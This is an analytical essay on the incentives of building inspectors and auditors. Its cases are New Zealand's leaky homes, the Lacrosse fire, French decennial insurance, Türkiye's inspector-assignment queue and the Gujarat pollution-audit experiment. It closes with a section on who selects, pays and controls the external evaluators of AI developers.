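When an inspector misses a defect, the building's owner usually pays for the repair. The law could instead make the inspector pay, and could require every inspector to carry professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims for negligent work. In theory, insurers would then do much of a regulator's job. Because they lose money when an inspector is careless, they should charge careless firms more and refuse to cover the worst.

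Suppose a careful certifier's mistakes cost an insurer $5,000 a year on average and a careless certifier's cost $20,000. If the insurer can tell them apart, the careless firm pays about four times as much for cover. If the law also requires certifiers to have insurance, a firm that no insurer will accept has to close. But an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge both about $12,500, and the careful firm gets no discount for its extra visits. Insurance then makes matters worse, because the insurer pays damages that might have deterred the careless firm, which lowers L in the honest-reporting condition.

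Insurers learn who is careless mainly from claims, and claims about buildings arrive late. New Zealand experienced this delay in the 1990s and 2000s, when tens of thousands of fairly new buildings leaked and rotted.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

Until the early 1990s, New Zealand's building bylaws mostly specified how to build. The Building Act 1991, fully in force from January 1993, introduced a performance-based code, which sets out what a building must achieve and leaves the method open. A builder could follow an officially approved solution or propose an alternative. The council or a private certifier had to be satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that the alternative would work.

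In February 2002 the national building regulator asked a group chaired by Don Hunn to find out why so many new homes were leaking. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) attributes the leaks partly to fashion. Buyers wanted a Mediterranean look, with flat plastered walls, enclosed balconies and little or no roof overhang. Builders achieved this look cheaply by fixing sealed panels to a timber frame. They often skimped on flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints and windows, and sometimes left them out.

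Designers of traditional walls assume that some rain will get past the outer surface, so they give the water a way to drain and the wood a chance to dry. The sealed walls had no such drainage, so water that entered through a crack stayed inside. Many frames were also made of untreated timber, which seemed to decay much faster when wet. Hunn's group saw frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction.

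Owners could hire a private certifier instead of the council to check the plans and the work. Hunn and colleagues found that both kinds of inspector often accepted product appraisals and other people's written statements without further scrutiny, and judged their inspections inadequate. The official guidance on leaks and durability helped inspectors little because it contained no measurable test. Letting owners choose their inspector therefore cannot explain the whole failure. Companies that built standard houses in large numbers generally avoided the leaks, which suggests that familiar designs protected buyers better than either kind of inspector did.

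An insurer setting premiums in the 1990s had no way to foresee claims on the scale that later estimates implied. Even in 2002, nobody knew how much the repairs would cost. In August of that year Hunn's group made a rough estimate for apartments with the sealed cladding. If half of them needed repairs at 20,000 New Zealand dollars each, fixing a decade's construction would cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. Press reports suggested more than NZ$1 billion, while some people in the industry thought even the group's figure was too high. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings. Its estimate covers a different set of buildings from the group's, so it does not simply correct the earlier figure.

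By April 2004, most insurers had cancelled leaky-home cover for both council and private building inspectors or added many exclusions, according to Good Returns' *Leaky Home Insurance Scare* (2004). Insurers stopped covering the risk for nearly everyone, so a certifier with a good record could lose cover along with a bad one. This contradicts the theory that insurers will drive out careless inspectors and keep careful ones.

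A council without insurance can still raise taxes to pay a claim, but a private firm has only its own assets. Owners were already pursuing certifiers. In Weathertight Homes Resolution Service's *Putman v Jenmark Homes* (2004), a couple brought a claim against Jenmark Homes, the private firm Approved Building Certifiers and three others. An owner who won such a case would recover little from a certifier that had neither insurance nor savings.

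New Zealand's Building Act 2004 ended private certification in its old form. It gave the work to accredited "building consent authorities", nearly all of them councils, which must pass regular checks of their procedures. But in August 2025 a lawyer told the national broadcaster that insurers were still generally unwilling to cover leaks (RNZ, 2025).

### Why councils paid other people's share

New Zealand's courts, unlike England's, let owners sue a council for negligent inspection. The council was often the only defendant left. Hunn and colleagues found abundant evidence of developers and builders liquidating their companies once a project was finished, so that dissatisfied buyers could not claim against them.

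The council then had to pay for the others because of joint and several liability, under which each party that contributed to a loss is liable to the owner for all of it. A party that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others, but cannot get it from a company that no longer exists. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. The table compares the two rules for a NZ$400,000 repair when a court finds the council, builder, developer and designer each 25% responsible and all but the council are insolvent. It also includes a 20% cap on the council's liability, which officials considered in 2017.

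| Rule | Council pays | Owner is left to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $400,000 (100%) | Nothing |
| Joint and several, with a 20% cap for councils | $80,000 (20%) | $320,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 (25%) | $300,000 |

Real cases came close to the first row. The *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which is responsible for building law, describes a claim over Nautilus, a 12-storey apartment block. Of the six defendants, only Auckland Council and one other were still solvent. The court held the council 20% responsible, but the council paid about 95% of the NZ$24 million award because the other solvent defendant could afford so little.

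A 2018 study by the consultancy Sapere estimated that missing defendants had shifted about NZ$332 million onto councils over the previous decade. This is the best national figure available but is uncertain because many settlements are confidential. The burden can be heaviest in small districts. In 2022 the press reported that Queenstown Lakes District Council faced a bill of NZ$162.9 million for a single property, enough to add NZ$305 a year to every property's local tax for 30 years.

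Joint and several liability is good at compensating owners, but it does little to deter the people who could prevent defects. A developer who plans to dissolve the company has little to lose from a leak. The council cannot dissolve itself, so it can still be made to pay, but the money comes from local taxpayers, who have no part in inspections. The inspector who missed the defect may pay nothing.

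Councils did change how they worked. MBIE says that fear of being sued has made them cautious in approving plans and inspecting sites, which causes delays and can discourage new methods. The deputy prime minister, David Seymour, similarly told RNZ that councils had become obstructive about innovative materials. After the leaky homes, though, homeowners would want councils to show some reluctance to approve an unfamiliar cladding. MBIE has no measure of how much of the extra scrutiny is wasted.

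### Making each party pay its own share

New Zealand's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, rejected proportionate liability in 1998 and again in 2014. It thought a blameless owner should not bear the loss when a builder disappears. But in 2014 it accepted that councils were acting as insurers of last resort, and recommended capping their liability. By 2025 proportionate liability had support from more than one political party, according to the lawyers Murison and Nikolic.

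The New Zealand government's *Building Amendment Bill* would apply proportionate liability to projects that receive a building consent at least a year after the bill becomes law. The bill had its first reading on 2 July 2026, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system*. In late November it was still before a select committee. The committee's report is due on 29 December, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026).

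The bill is meant to fill the gap in the bottom row of the table. According to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), most residential projects worth NZ$100,000 or more would need a home warranty, lasting at least ten years for structural defects and at least one year for other defective work. Under the warranty, a leak that appeared in the third year would be guaranteed cover only if it counted as structural. Architects, engineers and other design professionals would also have to carry indemnity insurance.

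How well a warranty fills the gap depends on when it pays. In most Australian states, the insurer pays only if the builder is insolvent, dead or missing, and owners can wait two years or more for repairs. Queensland's public scheme pays first and then pursues whoever was responsible. Victoria passed a law in June 2025 to adopt a similar scheme.

MBIE also expects proportionate liability to improve building work, because owners who can no longer rely on the council will choose builders more carefully. That may work for a family commissioning a house, but it is much less plausible for someone buying a finished flat, who did not choose the builder. The government's quality reviewers rated MBIE's analysis "partially meets", citing limited evidence for the expected change in consumer behaviour.

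The bill would also let councils transfer their inspection work to private bodies, two decades after New Zealand abandoned private certifiers. This time, builders would not choose the firm that inspects their work. Proportionate liability makes the idea more practical because a private inspector would no longer risk paying a bankrupt builder's share of the damages, but the inspector would also pay less for its own mistakes.

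### Dividing the damages at Lacrosse

Australia already uses proportionate liability, and after a fire at Melbourne's Lacrosse tower, a tribunal traced the loss to several professionals. The fire started on a balcony in 2014, from a cigarette butt in a plastic food container. Aluminium panels with a highly combustible plastic core helped the flames climb the outside wall to the roof.

Holding Redlich's *Shergold Weir Report, non-conforming building products and the future of certifiers* (2019) explains how the state's civil tribunal assigned responsibility. The architect had specified aluminium composite panels and approved a sample of the product used. The builder had chosen and installed that product. A fire engineer had written reports for the building surveyor, who then issued the permit.

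The tribunal ruled that the panels broke the building code and that the builder was primarily liable to the owners but could recover money from the fire engineer, the surveyor and the architect. The fire engineer, which bore the largest share, had not carried out the investigation that would have revealed the problem. The tribunal also criticised the fire engineer for using template language without much attention to what it meant. The other professionals had each known enough to suspect the panels but had failed to conclude that they were unlawful.

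The ruling gave surveyors a reason to read a specialist's report critically before relying on it. It also gave them a reason to collect more signed statements, which would help them in court but would not reduce the risk of fire. Which they do more depends partly on whether they know enough to challenge a fire engineer.

Lacrosse was also an unusually easy loss to trace. The fire had a known starting point, the same panels covered the wall, and the reports and permits survived. Even so, the tribunal's decision on who should pay ran to 227 pages and came more than four years after the fire. A slow leak is harder to trace because it may involve a poor drawing, a missing flashing, untreated timber and a hurried inspection, and a large site can have more than 50 subcontractors.

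### When insurers leave at the same time

The cladding fires made insurers reconsider every building with similar panels. Around 2019, insurers in Australia and England sharply raised the price of indemnity cover for building professionals, and many excluded combustible cladding. An article in The Fifth Estate, an Australian news site on sustainable building, described an emerging crisis of unaffordable premiums for consultants and certifiers. It said Lambert's 2015 review of certification in New South Wales had warned of the risk.

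Exclusions affect old work as well as new. Indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the professional did the work. A certifier who approved a tower in 2012 and renewed a policy in 2019 with a cladding exclusion could lose cover for cladding claims on the tower. Better inspections in 2019 could not change the 2012 approval, so certifiers had no way to avoid the loss.

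If a government requires full insurance cover, certifiers who cannot buy it must stop work, and half-finished buildings lose their inspectors. Several Australian states instead accepted policies with exclusions, which let certifiers carry on, but an owner with dangerous cladding may then have a claim that no insurer will pay. England's private inspectors also needed insurance to take on projects, so if a firm lost its policy, its work could go back to the council.

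Australia had faced a similar shortage of insurance after the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001. States responded by capping the liability of some professional groups, including engineers and surveyors. The caps made cover easier to buy but also reduced what a careless professional could lose.

New Zealand's bill would let the government suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became scarce or unaffordable. MBIE presents this as a way to keep construction going during a market failure. But insurers are most likely to withdraw just after discovering a widespread defect, when new owners have the most reason to want protection. If the warranties were suspended while proportionate liability was in force, those owners could have to bear a bankrupt builder's entire share of the loss.

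### What France does differently

France ties inspection to insurance on the building itself. Temizel and Aladağ (2025), in *Root-cause analysis of building inspection firm-based problems encountered in Turkish building audit*, describe a compulsory ten-year policy for structural safety and an optional two-year policy for parts that wear out. Construction of an ordinary building can begin once the authorities grant a permit, and no public inspector has to visit during the work. Many owners still hire private inspectors, called technical controllers, because inspection lowers the premium for the compulsory policy.

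Before work starts, the French owner buys a policy that pays for serious defects without waiting for a court to decide who caused them. The insurer can then recover the money from the builders responsible and their insurers. The Lacrosse owners received compensation only after the lengthy argument over fault, whereas French insurers can have much of that argument among themselves while the repairs go ahead. The policy also remains in force if the builder goes bankrupt.

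The more important effect for inspection is that someone with money at stake wants the controller to find defects. Unlike a developer who will soon sell the flats, an insurer that will pay for cracks until the tenth year has good reason to want more site visits, and it can offer a lower premium to get them. If insurers stop giving discounts for inspections by a controller who approves anything, that controller is worth less to the developer. The owner can still choose the inspector, but the insurer's discounts affect which one costs the least overall.

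Whether liability and insurance keep inspectors honest depends on insurers keeping track of controllers and acting on what they learn. The NHBC had to pay for defects under its warranties, but it was still reluctant to upset English housebuilders. An insurer that competes for a developer's business can be tempted to overlook weak inspection, especially if the claims are years away. Making insurance compulsory does not stop insurers from competing on leniency.

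French owners pay for the insurance, and for any controller they hire, before anyone knows whether the building has a defect. The premium covers legal disputes and administration as well as repairs. Insurers are also likely to charge more for untested materials or refuse to cover them. In New Zealand in the 1990s, this would have cost cladding manufacturers money but helped home buyers.

Temizel and Aladağ discuss France only briefly, as a comparison for Türkiye, and do not show that French buildings have fewer defects. They do show that insurance can be part of the decision to inspect, rather than becoming relevant only when someone sues years later.

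### When insurers can do the policing

Insurance can discipline an inspector only if somebody can trace a loss to that inspector's work. Otherwise insurers learn little from a claim about who was careless, and they can't charge careful inspectors lower premiums. Confidential settlements make losses harder to trace. Hunn and colleagues complained that owners were settling leaky-home cases in secret, which hid information that could have prevented more such cases. A public record of defects and inspections would help insurers as much as regulators.

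The losses also have to be independent enough to pool. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certifiers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and more than twenty less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 approved the same cladding, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody discovers it is dangerous, the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion in the year of the discovery. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the $1 billion bill may bankrupt the insurer or lead it to leave the market. An insurer of AI developers could face the same problem if thousands of businesses relied on one flawed model.

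Even an isolated loss can exceed a certifier's insurance. A certifier with $5 million of cover could pay for many defective bathrooms, but only about a thirtieth of a bill as large as Queenstown's, treating the two currencies as equal. The insurer pays nothing above the policy limit, so it has no reason to charge for the risk of larger claims. Compensation also cannot undo a death caused by a defect, although the threat of a claim might have prevented the death.

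Finally, the claim has to arrive while someone can still pay it. Temizel and Aladağ report that inspection firms in Türkiye are liable for five years, while German audit engineers can remain responsible for up to 30. A longer period covers more defects that are slow to appear, but it deters only firms that expect to still be in business. In the litigation over Auckland's Gore Street Apartments, MBIE found that businesses linked to several of the 15 defendants were still trading, although the companies that owed the money had gone into liquidation. Extending liability from ten years to thirty would have made no difference to those companies, but an insurance policy that the owner had to buy before construction began would still have been available to pay the claim.

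## What happens when the builder no longer chooses the inspector?

Türkiye stopped letting building owners choose their inspection firms on 1 January 2019. Since then, a government computer system has assigned a private firm to each new building that needs one. A firm that reports a defect no longer risks losing the owner's next project to a more lenient rival. Researchers have hardly measured the effect on Turkish buildings. Economists have better evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where they tested a similar change on pollution auditors.

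### From owner's choice to assignment

In 1999, earthquakes in north-western Türkiye killed thousands of people and exposed the poor construction of many buildings. In 2001, parliament passed a building inspection law that gave private firms the job of checking plans, materials and site work, first in 19 provinces and from 2011 in the whole country.

*Türk Yapı Denetim Sisteminde Denetçinin Rolü ve Almanya'daki Uygulama ile Karşılaştırılması* (Elveren and Erdal, 2025) describes the firms' duties. Only engineers and architects may own a firm, and it may do no business other than inspection, so it cannot sell design work to the people it inspects. If the builder departs from the approved plans, the firm must tell the local authority, usually the municipality, within three working days. The municipality still issues the permits.

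At first, owners could sign a contract with any licensed firm. *Yapı Denetim Komisyon Raporu* (2024), by the İzmir branch of the chamber of electrical engineers (EMO), criticizes the fact that contractors took over the role of client in practice, though the law gave it to the owner. The firms then depended on the people whose work they were checking. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the 2019 change was meant to end these close commercial ties.

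### How the system picks a firm

Each city has a separate list of firms for each of three groups of buildings. A lot drawn in front of a notary sets the opening order, and every firm starts with zero points. When a firm takes on a building, it gains points equal to the price of the inspection contract. The next building goes to the firm with the fewest points. If two firms are tied, the one with the lower document number goes first.

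Suppose the lot puts three firms in the order A, B, C, and four contracts then arrive, worth 100, 60, 80 and 50.

| Contract | Price | Goes to | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 60 | B | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Third | 80 | C | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Fourth | 50 | B | 100 | 110 | 80 |

B gets the fourth contract because its first contract was the smallest, even though A has waited longer. The fifth goes to C. Over time, the rule gives every firm on a list about the same value of work, whatever owners think of the firm.

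The inspection fee is the building's floor area multiplied by an official cost per square metre and a set rate (Mondaq, 2019). Temizel and Aladağ put the rate at 1.43% of the construction cost. If the official cost were 15,000 lira per square metre, the fee for a building of 2,000 square metres would be 429,000 lira, whichever firm inspected it.

An owner who dislikes the assigned firm has few ways to remove it. Either side can end the contract only on limited grounds, such as a breach of its terms, a change of ownership or a halt in construction of at least six months, and only if the ministry's provincial office agrees. Contracts signed before 2019 kept their own terms, so the old system ended gradually.

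An owner might still have ended a contract on one of the permitted grounds in the hope of getting a different firm. The ministry addressed this in an amendment that took effect in July 2019 (Çevre ve Şehircilik Bakanlığı, *Yapı Sahipleri ile Yapı Denetimi Hizmet Sözleşmesi İmzalayacak Yapı Denetim Kuruluşlarının*, 2019). Under the amendment, the original firm has first claim on the job when work resumes, provided it did not cause the termination and is still eligible. In the honest-reporting condition, these rules bring q, the chance that a true fail drives the client away, close to zero for both the current building and the next one.

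### Could a builder wait for the right firm?

The Turkish system assigns firms by queue rather than at random, so anyone who knows the scores knows which firm comes next. After the third contract in the example, B is next with 60 points, while C has 80. A builder who prefers C can wait until someone else's building goes to B. A builder with two projects can avoid the wait by entering the smaller one first. If its fee is 25, it would go to B and raise B's score to 85, leaving C next in line for the larger project.

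The owner's side has some control over the timing because one of the owner's designers enters the building's details into the system. The lists may also move slowly enough for such timing to work. EMO İzmir Şubesi counted more than 280,000 assignments by early 2024, or about 150 a day. If these were spread evenly over 81 provinces with three lists each, each list would get one roughly every day and a half. Lists in big cities move much faster, so another application could easily upset the plan there.

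There seems to be no published evidence that builders do this, and they would need to know the firms' scores to do it. The ministry could remove the opportunity by drawing firms at random and giving better odds to those with lower scores. That would still share out the work fairly evenly over time.

Builders can also ask for one firm to inspect several buildings. If the same contractor is building two or more on one city block, and the designers enter them all within 30 days, the provincial office can approve them as a cluster. A single firm travels less and knows the whole site, but a builder could determine which firm inspects an entire estate by timing the application well.

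False information can also influence the assignment. Entering the wrong building group sends the job to a different list, and describing a new building as an extension can keep it with the firm that inspects the building next to it. The ministry has changed its penalties for this several times. The latest version, Çevre, Şehircilik ve İklim Değişikliği Bakanlığı's *Yapı Sahipleri ile Yapı Denetimi Hizmet Sözleşmesi İmzalayacak Yapı Denetim Kuruluşlarının* (2023), requires the assigned firm to confirm the building's details before the municipality approves the permit. If the details later prove wrong and the firm should not have had the job, it loses its place on the lists for 60 days, even though the owner's designer entered the data.

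Firms may also want to choose their clients, refusing a small or distant job to wait for a better one. A firm that does not assign staff within 10 days, or 15 for a building of more than 50,000 square metres, loses the job and comes off the lists for 60 days. This penalty also discourages a firm from stepping aside because an owner has asked it to.

### What inspectors say about the new system

Inspectors still describe many of the problems associated with the old system. Temizel and Aladağ interviewed ten inspectors about 20 problems that earlier studies had traced to inspection firms. The leading causes included weak supervision and penalties by the ministry, low wages, low fees and too few staff. Firms hired new graduates at low pay, and some inspectors did little more than sign the papers. The researchers also doubt that inspectors are independent, because private firms still employ them.

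Some of these complaints may be out of date, since the studies that supplied the list of problems go back to 2010. For example, the interviewees said price competition led firms to charge less than the official minimum fee. This is hard to reconcile with fixed fees and assigned work, unless firms secretly return part of the fee. All ten interviewees were inspectors, who have an interest in higher fees and wages.

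The ministry does punish firms. Temizel and Aladağ cite 154,682 audits of inspection firms, which led to 85.5 million lira in fines and 3,165 temporary project bans. That is about one ban for every 49 audits and roughly 550 lira in fines per audit. With about 60 audits for each of the 2,580 firms now operating, the number of audits may matter less than what auditors look at and what happens afterwards. The totals have no starting date, so they cannot show whether firms behaved better after 2019.

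Severe penalties can leave unfinished projects without an inspector, as the Dutch suspensions also showed. When the ministry closes a firm indefinitely, its projects need a new inspector, and EMO İzmir Şubesi reports that other firms do not want them. A new firm has to take responsibility for a building whose foundations it never inspected.

Erol and Dede (2022) surveyed 110 people in Yalova, a province near Istanbul, for *A stakeholder-based review of the building inspection system in Turkey*. Fewer than half thought the system was adequate, though most did not agree that the buildings had structural problems. Inspection firms rated their own performance 3.57 out of 5, while designers rated it 2.29. Every group except contractors thought contractors did worse than inspection firms. The survey did not compare the new system with the old one.

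*Yapı Denetim Mevzuatında Tespit Edilen Problemlerin Osmaniye İli Özelinde Değerlendirilmesi* (Boysal and Güvel, 2023) reports a survey of 267 people in the southern province of Osmaniye, including 135 staff from its 15 inspection firms. Of these staff, 54% earned the minimum wage and 69% received no technical training. Yet 60% of the staff thought the official fee rate was high enough. If they are right, firms could afford to pay and train their staff better but have little reason to do so.

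Assigning inspectors to builders may even increase the inspectors' incentive to skimp. A firm gets its turn in the queue and the same fee however carefully it inspects, so it can't win clients by being either lenient or thorough. Unless somebody checks its work, it saves money with every site visit it skips.

The queue can also spread a firm's work across a province. EMO İzmir Şubesi calculates that an electrical inspector can be responsible for 180,000 square metres of construction, or about 100 sites, and says nobody can inspect that many properly. Some firms provide no vehicle and have inspectors sign off buildings they have not visited. The fee does not rise with distance, and Temizel and Aladağ's interviewees said remote sites get fewer and poorer inspections, which they listed among the main problems. A firm that chose its own clients could concentrate on one district. Smaller assignment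 areas or a travel allowance would help, but a smaller area could leave very few firms on the list, which would make assignments easier to predict.

Builders have also kept some financial power over inspectors. For buildings of more than 3,000 square metres, they pay the fee in instalments, and 71% of the inspection staff in Osmaniye agreed that payments after the first 10% usually came late. An inspection firm waiting for payment has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the builder, even if the builder cannot replace it. For smaller buildings, the whole fee is due at once, and nearly nine in ten of the staff thought this helped inspection.

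Some pressure on inspectors is unrelated to fees. EMO İzmir Şubesi describes owners and contractors who push inspectors to ignore unauthorised work, and inspectors who face threats and violence, including shootings. An honest report may also lead to no action. In Boysal and Güvel's survey, 13 of the 16 municipal staff said that when they found work that broke the permit, they did not notify the ministry's provincial office about those responsible.

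### Are the buildings safer?

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the quality of Turkish buildings before and after the change. Most of the earlier research that Temizel and Aladağ review consists of local questionnaires and interviews. One team interviewed staff at four inspection firms after the earthquakes of February 2023. Such interviews can show what inspectors think went wrong, but not how often buildings failed.

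Some buildings that had passed inspection collapsed in the 2023 earthquakes in southern Türkiye. These collapses are not good evidence against assigning inspectors, because the new system was only four years old and owners had probably chosen the inspectors for most of the inspected buildings in the region. A fair comparison would have to match each building's damage with its inspection contract date, its design and the strength of the shaking at the site.

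Even that comparison might not isolate the effect of assignment, because other rules changed at about the same time. Türkiye adopted a new earthquake code in 2018. Around 2019 it also introduced electronic tracking of concrete samples, which *Yapı performansında elektronik beton izleme sisteminin etkilerinin incelenmesi* describes. An inspector puts a chip inside each sample taken on site, and the laboratory's press sends the test result automatically. This makes it harder to swap a weak sample for a strong one. If newer buildings have stronger concrete, electronic tracking may explain more of the improvement than the change in how inspectors are assigned.

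The queue could, however, make firms easier to compare, because it should give each firm on a list a similar mix of builders over time. If one firm reports far fewer defects than the others, the most likely reason is how it inspects, and the ministry would know where to send its own inspectors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat had a private audit system with many of the usual safeguards. From 1996, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

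Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test new audit rules at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

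Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew these checks might happen, but not when.

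In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter of auditors earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors there did not know that their work might be checked, and the researchers did not give the results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay, so the back-checks gave a fair measure of ordinary reporting.

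When clients chose their auditors, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low figure would have attracted attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the board reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. Honest reports can change how plants are run when plant operators expect someone to act on those reports.

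Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at plants that the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Reporting therefore improved when a firm's income no longer depended on the plant it audited, without any need to replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Assignment, fee pool or back-checks?

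The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but they did not randomise that change separately. Randomly assigning auditors to plants might have achieved most of the improvement on its own, or very little of it.

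There are good reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If auditors were back-checked but still chosen by the plant, they would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If they were assigned but paid less than the work costs, they would still have to skip measurements. If they were paid generously but not back-checked, they could keep the extra money and also take side payments from the plant.

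The invented example from the honest-reporting condition shows how two of the parts, back-checks and assignment, combine. In that example, a false pass had a 2% chance of bringing a $50,000 penalty, and an honest fail cost an average of $12,000 in lost business. If back-checks raised the chance of punishment to 20%, the expected penalty would be $10,000, still less than the cost of honesty. If assignment also halved the chance of losing the client, that cost would fall to $6,000, and the inspector would be better off reporting truthfully.

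Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. Auditors under the new rules received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than plants normally paid, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no checks would have taken the raise and kept inventing readings.

The fee pool was also more generous than most governments could offer, because the researchers raised the money for the study and the plants did not have to pay for their auditors. A permanent pool would need to collect fees from the inspected companies, which might resist or pay late, as some Turkish builders do. But if the pool paid inspectors on time and collected the debts itself, a late payer would have less power over the inspector.

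Türkiye assigns inspectors and fixes their fees, but neither the fee formula nor the assignment queue rewards accuracy. We therefore cannot infer from Gujarat's better results that the Turkish system works equally well, or from Turkish inspectors' complaints that assignment fails when combined with back-checks.

Buildings are also harder to back-check than factory chimneys. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, although the plant's emissions may have changed by then. On a building site, plasterboard may cover the fire sealing within ten days, so the second inspector has to arrive before the work is covered or pay to have it reopened. Many inspection decisions also involve judgement, so two honest inspectors can disagree. Paying inspectors for accuracy would need clear standards for which disagreements count as errors.

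The experiment lasted two years, and auditors and plants might have found ways around the rules given more time. Around 30% of the plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, some because they had closed or disputed that the requirement applied to them. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, in which the pollution board's own staff inspected some plants more often. They reported in 2018 that doubling the inspections improved compliance only slightly. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random, and officials using their own judgement were better at finding the worst polluters. Random back-checks are still useful for testing auditors, because an auditor cannot predict them and the results show how common false reports are. A regulator that mainly wants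 to find the most dangerous sites should choose most of its visits by risk.

### Germany's checking engineers

An authority can also appoint an inspector by judgement instead of by queue or lottery. German states license experienced structural engineers as checking engineers, who review another engineer's calculations and inspect the structure during construction. German building control grew stricter during industrialisation, and Elveren and Erdal link the growing concern with safety to fires such as the one that destroyed much of Hamburg in 1842.

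Germany's model rules, which the states adapt, distinguish two roles. The building authority commissions a checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*), who acts on its behalf. The owner commissions a checking expert (*Prüfsachverständiger*) under a private contract. Both need official recognition and must be independent of the project, but states differ in which one they use for a particular kind of building.

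When the authority appoints the engineer, the engineer can reject a beam without risking the owner's next project. The authority can also pick someone who knows long-span roofs or tall concrete frames. That would answer the Australian developers' objection that an assigned certifier might lack the right skills. England's advisory panel wants its proposed public bodies to match inspectors to projects in a similar way. But officials may favour engineers they know, or those who help them clear a backlog quickly. A published record of appointments would make favouritism easier to spot.

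When the owner appoints the inspector, the inspector again has an incentive to please the client. Strict licensing may weaken that incentive, because a senior engineer who loses official recognition loses a valuable source of income, but only if someone reviews the inspector's work.

Researchers could use Germany to test how much it matters who appoints the checking engineer, since engineers with similar qualifications work under both arrangements. They could give a sample of approved designs to a second engineer who did not know who had commissioned the first check, and count the errors missed under each arrangement. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

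## Who checks AI developers today, and on whose terms?

A builder in New South Wales must use a certifier but can choose which one, while most AI developers can still refuse outside checks of their confidential work. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer would have. A few got earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts drafted case by case, and developers had a large say in when those evaluators tested, what they examined and what they published.

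Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has since signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge makes it more embarrassing for a company to refuse an evaluation, but the terms of each evaluation still matter.

### Four kinds of supplier

Nonprofit evaluators, commercial firms and government institutes test AI models. Certification bodies instead check how a company manages its AI work. Terms vary by contract, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

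| | Nonprofit evaluator (METR) | Commercial testing firm | Government institute (UK, US) | ISO/IEC 42001 certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | The developer, by agreeing to work with it | The developer | The developer, by agreeing to be tested | The company that wants the certificate |
| Who pays? | Donors and some public bodies; developers provide free use of models | Usually the developer | Taxpayers | The company |
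| What access does it get? | From ten days' use of a model to a desk in the developer's offices | Whatever the contract allows | Models before release and, in some cases, internal documents | Policies, records and staff |
| Who controls publication? | METR writes the report; the developer can usually redact it and has sometimes had a veto | Whoever the contract says | The institute and the developer, by agreement | The company, which can publish the certificate and keep the audit report private |
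| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No, under voluntary testing | No, though it can refuse the certificate |

The government institutes have the best record of changing what developers release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In some of these collaborations, testers received internal documents and the model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so a displeased developer cannot cut their income, although it may be able to refuse them access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do all the auditing themselves.

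Commercial firms could add staff quickly, but their income may depend on the companies they test. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consulting company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. A consultancy may hope to sell a developer other services, which would make V, the value of the client's future business, much larger than the fee for one evaluation. Few companies train frontier models, so losing one client could cost a specialist firm much of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues draw a warning from financial auditing, where scandals such as Enron showed the risk of auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients.

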